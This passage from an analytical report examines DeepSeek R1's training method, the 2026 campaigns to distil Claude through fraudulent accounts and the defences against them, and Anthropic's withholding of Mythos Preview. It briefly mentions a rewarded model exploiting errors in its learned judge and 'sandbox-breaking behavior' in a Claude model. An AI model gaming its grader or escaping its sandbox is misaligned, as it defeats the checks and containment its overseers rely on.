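DeepSeek had to choose among several plausible methods, and some of them failed. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reward each correct step of the reasoning. But steps are hard to define and check, and if another model is trained to judge them, the model being rewarded can learn to exploit the judge's errors. DeepSeek also tried tree search, which programs use to explore possible moves in chess and Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a model to judge unfinished answers well enough. Its early experiments with small models also failed.

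The method that worked was simpler. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it had trained only to predict text, and repeated these steps:

1. Give the model 32 questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer or programming tasks with tests.
2. Have it write 16 answers to each question, with the reasoning first and the final answer after it.
3. Reward each answer for being correct and for following the required format, whatever the reasoning looks like.
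4. Compare each reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

   advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

5. Adjust the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model can change at once.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The strength of the starting model therefore matters very much, because a strong model gets enough answers right to learn from.

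After 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's score on AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had grown much longer, and it had begun to recheck its work without being shown how. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

To produce R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand cleaned-up examples and repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 examples of correct reasoning, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

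DeepSeek tested whether the method works on a model that had not been trained on o1's reasoning. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's finished version. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, another developer could reproduce the main effect without access to o1's hidden reasoning.

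### How close R1 came

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, which was stronger than the preview. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
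| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on tasks where a program can easily check the answers, which are the kind DeepSeek had trained it on. It was well behind on factual knowledge, which this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't teach. On the ECI, it passed o1-preview but not the full o1.

The 4.3-month lag also depends on the start date used. OpenAI had presumably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer. But most of R1's ingredients were older than o1's announcement or unrelated to it. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* says that DeepSeek had developed them gradually during 2024, including the reinforcement learning algorithm, and that an efficient base model was most of the difficulty. A company without such a model would have needed longer to match o1.

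Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little to the total. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* labels even the GPT-4o estimate, 3.8 × 10^25, "low-precision". The R1 figure may be slightly too high, because Epoch AI assumed that each round of reinforcement learning used 128 times as many answers as DeepSeek later reported.

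If the tenfold difference is real, it comes mostly from DeepSeek's cheaper base model, so it is weak evidence of what copying o1's method costs. Adding reasoning is cheap once a company knows the method and has a good base model. At $2 per chip-hour, training V3-Base cost about $5.3 million. Turning it into R1 cost another $294,000, less than 6% as much, not counting staff and failed experiments.

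### A partial copy of AlphaFold 2

Followers had a harder time with an earlier system, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and far outperformed its rivals at a contest in late 2020. DeepMind did not publish the full method until July 2021, about seven months later. By then, a small team of academics had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho writes that the academics who built RoseTTAFold had a high-level outline of AlphaFold 2's design, but not the detailed architecture or the training techniques. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much computation, which may explain part of the difference, though Ho suspects that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient design. The outline was enough to reach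 most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but the system had many interacting parts, and the academics did not reproduce its full accuracy before DeepMind published.

### Four ways a method reaches followers

Spillover is knowledge passing from the leader to its followers. The simplest kind is proof that something is possible. Once a rival has succeeded, a company can put more people and chips on the problem with less fear of wasting them. Followers would still get this proof if the leader stopped publishing papers, because a product or announcement is enough to provide it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview even though it withheld the model.

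Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. This too would continue if companies stopped publishing, but it may help Chinese followers less than American ones. According to Ho, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Researchers also take ideas with them when they move from smaller companies and universities to the leading companies.

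Papers give the most detail about a method, but the leading developer can stop publishing them immediately. Followers can still learn from each other. DeepSeek had described its reinforcement learning algorithm in an earlier paper, and its report on R1 gave other developers a working method and described attempts that had failed.

Finally, anyone who can use a product can study its behaviour, and the leading developer can prevent this only by restricting access to the model itself. Users could still see from OpenAI's summaries that o1 reasoned at length and checked its work. The full reasoning, which OpenAI hid, was more valuable because rivals could have trained on it. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to turn other base models into capable reasoners.

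A leading developer that publishes nothing but keeps selling its best model therefore keeps the idea secret only briefly and the details for longer. The value of those details depends on how complicated the method is.

### Why copying may not make up for tenfold less computation

Ho argues that copying helps followers keep up but probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computation. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. Copying would have to help followers much more than leaders to make up for that difference, and Ho doubts that it does. Leaders read papers too, and they can study an open-weight model in more detail than followers can study a closed one.

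Copying also takes time. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. In practice, the company must first find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy a complete method.

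A leader can keep advancing while others copy its method, as OpenAI did with its next model, o3. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI used ten times as much computation to train o3 in reasoning as it had for o1, and released o3 only four months after o1. DeepSeek had reproduced the method but may not have been able to scale it up as fast. Open-weight models took about two months longer to pass o3 on the ECI than to pass o1.

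Ho admits that his evidence is limited and that breakthroughs like reasoning models may be an exception. His argument is also about catching the leader, which is harder than catching a stored model. Spending ten times as much on training adds about 9 ECI points, which is roughly what the frontier gains in seven months. A follower could therefore never catch the leader and still overtake any given stored model in well under a year.

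### How much of the difference is secret?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much private technique matters. They collected training data and scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted this equation:

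ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computation) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The developer effect measures how much better one company's models perform than others trained with the same amount of computation at about the same time. The remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model.

Computation explained 32% of the differences in score between all 809 models, and shared progress explained 3% to 10%, depending on the sample. Differences between developers explained 14% to 18% by the main estimate, and up to 34% in some samples. Much of the remaining variation was between models from the same company. Shared progress cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year, which is close to the lower estimates of yearly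 improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to computation. This result depends partly on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 operations to train, 5,000 times as many as Meta's Llama 2-70B. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, or about 80 times as many. If that figure is used in the equation and everything else is unchanged, computation accounts for about 60% of the improvement from Llama 2-70B to GPT-4.5, shared progress for just under 30% and the developer effect for just over 10%. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the outside estimates and still found computation to be the largest factor at the frontier.

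The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, includes good training data, skilled engineering and learning from stronger models, whether or not the company publishes what it did. DeepSeek, which publishes a great deal, has an estimated 2.3-fold efficiency advantage over small developers. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about tenfold, but the estimate is so uncertain that OpenAI may have no advantage at all. The study therefore can't show whether OpenAI had private methods that DeepSeek lacked.

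The main analysis also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data did not include the computation they use while answering. The analysis therefore misses the most important unpublished method of the period. When Mertens and colleagues added these models, computation mattered less at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

Methods matter more for older capabilities. Among major developers, the computation needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, with shared progress and developer effects contributing about equally. Without shared progress, it would have fallen only tenfold, according to the same equation. If developers stopped publishing their methods, that might therefore have less effect on who leads than on how quickly the computation needed to replace an old model falls.

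### What developers still publish

Leading developers had begun to withhold their methods well before o1. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, leaves out the model's size, training computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategically important.

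By 2026, Mertens and colleagues could find only outside estimates of how many parameters the largest closed models had and how much text was used to train them. Most frontier developers have also disclosed little about how they train reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* names DeepSeek as the main exception. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, so anyone can still run the model, while OpenAI has retired o1-preview from its service for developers and plans to retire o1.

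Closed developers already publish so little that today's open-weight lag of four to seven months includes most of the effect of withholding papers. If the leaders stopped publishing entirely, the lag would probably grow by less than one might expect. It could grow much more if Chinese developers also stopped, because they now supply many of the details that other followers use.

### A simple idea with a public hint

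R1 is weak evidence that secrecy fails in general. OpenAI had announced the central idea and shown that it worked, and the method turned out to be simple. It rewards the model for correct answers without prescribing how to reach them. DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm and was close to finishing a strong base model. A method that combines hundreds of small improvements, or depends on expensive private data, would be harder to copy, as the academics found with AlphaFold 2.

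The famous cases are also a biased sample, because people can see the result when a rival copies a method but may never learn of a method that a company kept secret. Followers may have lacked such methods for years, which could partly explain why they remain months behind.

Keeping a method secret mostly affects how soon a free model will be as good as a frozen copy. If followers take three months longer to work out a new method, the copy may stay ahead of free downloads for about three months longer. The copy still falls behind the leader just as fast, because the leader already has the method.

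## Training on a rival's outputs: the 2026 distillation dispute

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a developer acquire some of a leading rival's abilities without learning its secret methods. In 2026, American developers and government agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale. The dispute matters to the holder of a frozen copy because open-weight models would take longer to match the copy if their developers had no stronger model to distill.

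### Matching probabilities and copying text

In the strict sense, distillation trains one model (the student) to match the probabilities that another (the teacher) gives to each possible next token. If the teacher gives token *w* the probability *p(w)* and the student gives it *q(w)*, training reduces

difference = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w))

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The difference is zero only when the two models agree. Suppose the teacher continues "Prices will" with "rise" 60% of the time, "increase" 30% and "fall" 10%. The student can learn all three numbers from one example.

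A customer of a closed model normally sees only the text, in this case the word "rise", and not the probabilities behind it. Most of what people now call distillation is training on such text, though Epoch AI considers this usage inaccurate. The student learns to make the teacher's words more likely. The teacher writes "rise" in 60% of samples, so with enough of them the result is the same as training on the probabilities, but this takes far more text. A developer can also have the stronger model grade the student's answers, which scaling01 counts as distillation too.

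Anyone who has the teacher's weights can use the strict method for as long as they like. A follower without the weights must keep getting answers from someone who runs the model. A saved collection of answers covers only the questions people asked and what the teacher could do at the time, so the follower has to collect new answers to learn from the leader's next model.

### What Anthropic alleged in February

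In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers | shared payment methods, account data traced to specific researchers |
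| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agent work, coding, computer vision | account data matching senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by agents | account data, timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Although a single request can look harmless, Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests about the same narrow skills. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax considered the newest model's answers much more useful.

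Anthropic said it was highly confident in its findings and that other companies had seen some of the same activity, but it did not publish the account records. It also competes with the accused companies, and its statement argues for restrictions on chip exports to China. Even complete records would show only who collected the answers, not how much the answers improved a model. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. DeepSeek and MiniMax do not appear to have replied publicly.

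### Bigger campaigns and stronger defences

The practice continued after the accusation. In April, the White House promised to act against unauthorised distillation. Lawfare reports that Anthropic then told American lawmakers about a campaign in which operators linked to Alibaba collected 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million and Moonshot's at over 23 million. By then, Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February.

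Some of the material came from ordinary users. Anthropic says that companies bought saved conversations from resellers, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests. The customers thought they were using Kimi, and Moonshot saved at least some of Claude's answers for training.

According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, American officials raised the distillation dispute with Chinese regulators in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

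In September, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went further than Anthropic had. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. It advises American developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

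The agencies give no measurement to support the word "core", and part of their account is hard to reconcile with release dates. They say the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1 included Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1, and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain some of this, but the advisory doesn't mention them.

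Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. Martindale also notes that buying other people's conversations is harder to stop than direct distillation campaigns.

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the most valuable material for training another model. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a system that detects and blocks attempts to extract this reasoning, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The article also describes account bans, usage limits and charges for blocked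 requests. Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by turning this traffic away.

Even a reduction of that size might leave enough exchanges to train on. If it applied evenly to a campaign like Alibaba's, 1.5 to 15 million would still get through in three months. DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples to turn other base models into reasoning models, although it had chosen them carefully and they contained R1's full reasoning.

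Distillers can also switch to another teacher model. OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. IBTimes UK then relayed a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. The Information's report relies on anonymous sources, and no published records confirm it.

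On 16 November, the American government announced that it would further restrict China's access to chips, two days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen. Reuters had meanwhile reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that companies and universities openly use American models' answers to train smaller models. Much of this is routine industrial work, and distillation itself is not illegal.

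### Four students of R1

DeepSeek published one of the clearest demonstrations of what distillation can do. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, four months before R1, so the experiment also shows how far a newer teacher can raise an older model. Epoch AI compares the results:

| Model | Parameters | AIME (mathematics exam) | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
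|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 is much larger than its active parameter count suggests, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student scored within about 7 points of R1, and even the smallest student scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o.

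Smaller students score lower, but the size of the drop depends on the test. Between the largest student and the smallest, scores fall by about 10 points on MATH, 28 on GPQA and 44 on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing would give 25%, the smallest student shows little ability. Judged by MATH alone, a very small student would seem to learn nearly everything its teacher knows.

### A gain of several times in computation

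In the Epoch AI essay, Ho uses these results to estimate how much training computation distillation saves. Without a teacher, a developer would need several times as much pre-training computation to reach the same GPQA score, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same MATH score. Ho distrusts such a large difference between two tests and looks for evidence from a wider range of tasks.

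One example is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so the sixfold reduction in tokens is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models are another example, and may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

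One of these examples measures the amount of text and the other measures the size of the model. Ho concludes, without much confidence, that distillation can reduce the computation needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

Spending ten times as much on training adds about 9 ECI points. By a rough conversion, a three- to fivefold saving is therefore worth about 4 to 6 points, or three and a half to five months of frontier progress. If open-weight developers got that whole benefit from closed models and then lost it, their present lag of four to seven months would grow to roughly eight to twelve. The real effect would probably be smaller, because these developers could still learn from each other's models.

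Llama 3.3 70B gained nine points from training on R1's answers, equivalent to a tenfold increase in spending. Part of that gain came from becoming a reasoning model, which can happen only once. The leading Chinese models of 2026 could already reason, so new answers from Claude would be unlikely to help them as much.

The amount of text is less of an obstacle. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, at the same average length, would contain just over 1 billion tokens. The three companies in Anthropic's February statement may therefore have benefited very unequally.

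### How much distillation helped Kimi K3

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and used to build open models, thinks distillation contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". Moonshot attributes part of the improvement to changes in the model's design, training and data, which it says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. That is close to the lower end of the efficiency gain Ho thinks distillation could provide, although the better data could include answers from other models.

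Lambert's main argument is that most of the improvement in models now comes from reinforcement learning. Lambert and Brand explain in *Open models recap* that answers from a stronger model are most useful in fine-tuning, when the student model learns the basic pattern of a task. Developers used to get close to the frontier by doing more fine-tuning on such answers. Ho agrees that followers will probably have to do the reinforcement learning themselves.

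According to Lambert, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, takes the opposite view that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a strong model can grade the student model's attempts. Lambert replies that a large training run has tens of millions of attempts, so grading them with the best closed models would be slow and extremely expensive.

The February accusation supports part of each argument. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, as Thompson suspects, but its 150,000 exchanges would cover less than 1% of a run with 20 million attempts. Those exchanges might still have been valuable if DeepSeek used Claude's grades to train a cheaper grader of its own. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges also suggest that a determined company can get past limits on volume, though one long attempt by an agent may require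 dozens of exchanges.

Lambert also points out that the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Researchers have repeatedly used newer models to try to improve on open collections of reasoning examples, with disappointing results. One of the best collections still comes from QwQ-32B, an old model by current standards. He and Brand argue that many more companies would have matched K3 if collecting Claude's answers were enough.

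The security agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so this data could only have affected the last weeks of training. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer, and Anthropic says it did.

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that distillation may account for a small share of a Chinese model's total ability but a larger share of its advantage over American open models, because it helps turn a strong base model into one close to the frontier, which is expensive to do by trial and error. Sequoia offers no measurement, but its argument is compatible with Lambert's. Moonshot may have built most of K3's abilities itself and still used Claude's answers to save a month or two at the end.

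### Why nobody has measured the share

Anthropic says its research found that distillation can greatly improve coding, agent work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no figures. A proper test would train the same base model twice, once with the stronger model's answers and once without, and keep everything else the same. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a test using Claude's hidden reasoning, because they would have to reveal how they got it.

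In October 2026, SCSP, an American policy organisation, published the closest thing to a later quantitative study, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It counts the exchanges that Anthropic reported and compares the ECI scores of American and Chinese models. The gap in scores shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP acknowledges that such data can't separate the effects of distillation from the companies' own progress.

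scaling01 tried an indirect approach. Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, which might be when large-scale distillation began. But catching up is easier than leading, developers can train for the kinds of task in that index, and the ECI shows no similar acceleration. scaling01 attributes some of the gains to distillation and does not estimate how much.

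Another possible sign of distillation is weakness in fields where closed models refuse to answer, such as cyber attacks. GLM-5.2 did much worse in long cyber tests than on coding benchmarks, as one would expect if Z.ai had learned coding from Claude but couldn't get answers about attacks. But GLM-5.3 was much better at cyber tasks, and Anthropic says Z.ai distilled those abilities from American models too. Anthropic also reports that a student model can acquire dangerous skills from conversations that hardly mention them. If so, a model's performance on cyber tasks is weak evidence of how it was trained.

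Anthropic's new defences could provide better evidence. If they work and other developers copy them, Chinese models that start training in 2027 will have fewer answers to learn from, and a slowdown would suggest the answers had mattered. According to Rodriguez in *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese models were about six and a half months behind in late 2026. A change of a month or two would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation, especially if tighter chip restrictions took effect at the same time.

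For now, it seems more plausible that distillation puts the Chinese companies a few months ahead of where they would otherwise be, at most, than that it is the core of their work, as the agencies claim. If distillation stopped completely, a frozen copy of a closed model might therefore stay ahead of freely downloadable models for a few months longer.

### What newer outputs can do for a frozen copy

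The holder of a frozen copy can also train it on a newer model's outputs, since the Qwen2.5 results show that a model can learn from a teacher released after it. But someone who keeps a copy in case they lose access to the leading models would lose the teacher too if that happened. They would then depend on resold or leaked conversations, which defences like Anthropic's would make scarcer. OpenAI's terms also generally forbid customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models.

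Answers saved in advance take up little space, about 16 gigabytes for 4 billion tokens. But they go out of date just as the weights do. Suppose someone has a copy of GPT-5 and a large collection of answers from GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months later and scores 8 points higher. At best, fine-tuning on those answers would bring the copy close to GPT-5.5 on the tasks they cover, a gain of about eight and a half months. The copy would then fall behind again at the usual rate. Improving it further would require reinforcement learning, which takes chips, suitable tasks and people who know how to do it.

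An open-weight model is a more dependable teacher, because its developer can't take back a version that people have downloaded. Thinking Machines, an American company, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. However, developers may not keep releasing new open-weight models. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models.

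The holder of a copy can also use it as the teacher. The holder has the copy's full probabilities and all its reasoning, which customers of a closed model don't get. That makes it possible to use the strict method to train a smaller model that runs on fewer chips. The smaller model would probably lose some of the copy's factual knowledge, but more people could run it.

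## Claude Mythos Preview: measuring the gap when the best model is withheld

Outsiders can distill a model only if they can use it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model known at the time, but offered it only to selected partners. For two months, trailing developers could neither train on its answers nor test their own models against it. Published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with the best model on sale, so during those months they left out the strongest model.

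### Three starting dates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives the first two dates. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, after Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour for some assurance that it wouldn't damage internal systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before wide internal use, but this model had shown signs of unusual ability early in training. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cyber security. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

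On 9 June, Anthropic released a related model in two configurations. Fable 5 is available to the public and blocks risky work in biology and cyber security. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to trusted partners. Neither is Mythos Preview, and scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from it. The June date is also not clear-cut, because American export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 and, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, affected Fable as well.

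The April announcement came six weeks after internal use began in February, and Fable 5 was released nine weeks after the announcement. Any follower that matches Mythos Preview will therefore have a lag three and a half months longer if the count starts with internal use instead of public sale. The longer lag measures how far the follower is behind what the leader uses internally, while the shorter one measures how long paying customers had a capability that nobody could download.

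### A score of about 161

Epoch AI has not published an ECI score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated one with its own version of the index, but that version includes many private benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Several outsiders have converted Anthropic's score to Epoch AI's scale, and their estimates agree closely. One of them, scaling01, estimates 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Epoch AI's score of 160 for Fable 5 makes that estimate plausible.

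If Mythos Preview's score of 161 is right, Anthropic's hidden lead was large for only a few days. On 24 February, the best model on sale scored less than 155.5, more than 5 points below Mythos Preview. On 5 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.6. That cut the difference to 2.4 points, or about two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The lead may have been smaller than these scores suggest, because the early version that Anthropic's staff used may have been weaker than the one it announced, and OpenAI must have had GPT-5.4 Pro in-house before selling it.

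From April onwards, counting Mythos Preview would have added about 2 points to the 8-point gap that Epoch AI measured between open-weight and closed models.

A withheld model barely changes a backward-looking lag, because that lag depends only on when the frontier passed the follower's current level. Kimi K3 scored 157 and was 4.4 months behind GPT-5.4 Pro when Moonshot announced K3. The lag is 4.7 months if counted from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 4 points higher than K3, but the lag would be the same if it had scored 20 points higher.

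### When followers should reach it

The forward-looking lag does depend on how good the withheld model is. In July, scaling01 extended the trends of the two fastest Chinese developers, and of Chinese models as a whole, to estimate when each would reach 161. The original forecasts measure the lag from 7 April, and the table adds the other two starting dates.

| Trend | Forecast match | Lag from internal use | Lag from announcement | Lag from Fable 5's release |
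|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 9.9 months | 8.6 months | 6.5 months |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 10.2 months | 8.8 months | 6.7 months |
| All Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 12.4 months | 11.0 months | 8.9 months |

The forecasts' 90% intervals are wide, running from early November to late February for Moonshot and from late December to the following June for Chinese models as a whole.

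These intervals treat Mythos Preview's score of 161 as exact, but that score is an estimate. Moonshot's scores have risen by 13.8 points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would have matched Mythos Preview a month after K3 if Mythos Preview's true score is 158, the bottom of its interval, but would not match it until about March 2027 if the true score is 166.

The newest open-weight scores suggest a slightly earlier match than scaling01 expected. The forecasts used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, but the later estimate is 157. At its usual pace, Moonshot would have gone from 157 to 161 by around the end of October. But 157 was still the highest known open-weight score in mid-November, so a match around the end of the year remains a reasonable guess.

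Followers may match Mythos Preview much sooner in a single field than in general ability, because general ability requires catching up in many fields at once. In one test of building exploits, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview four months after the announcement.

### Other models kept in-house

A comparison of models on sale leaves out several that OpenAI had built but not released. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a stronger model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did not plan to release for months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) uses this case to argue that the public often sees only the second-best systems. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was also unreleased. That autumn, OpenAI withheld a new mathematics model and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor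 to its flagship.

Anthropic's in-house models have firmer dates, because the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. It released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that they are a variant of Model 3. Model 4 remains internal.

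The public therefore got Model 3 between six weeks and just over three months after its training ended, and by then Anthropic had a better model. METR also tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. So even customers with the newest model may not have its most capable version.

Anthropic has since moved from withholding a whole model to withholding particular skills. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and they score 74.6% and 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific work by agents. But when Fable 5.2 blocks a risky cyber request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 4.8 came out in late May, so for those requests an ordinary customer in November was using a model more than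 five months old, while vetted organisations could apply for the new one. The ECI would show almost none of this difference, because it measures general ability.

### Safety, cost and advantage

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview for safety reasons, particularly cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction, and the company judged the model's catastrophic risks to be low. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 as a general precaution. He expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could use Mythos Preview to attack essentially all software.

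Anthropic may also have withheld Mythos Preview because of its cost. In *Will It Mythos?*, swelljoe (2026) suspected that the model was too expensive to offer widely while Anthropic was short of computing capacity. To check the claims about the model's skill, swelljoe collected nine bugs that Mythos Preview had found, including only bugs that another leading model could recognise. Several other models could recognise all nine when pointed at the right code. Because swelljoe chose the bugs this way, the result is weak evidence of which models could find such bugs unaided.

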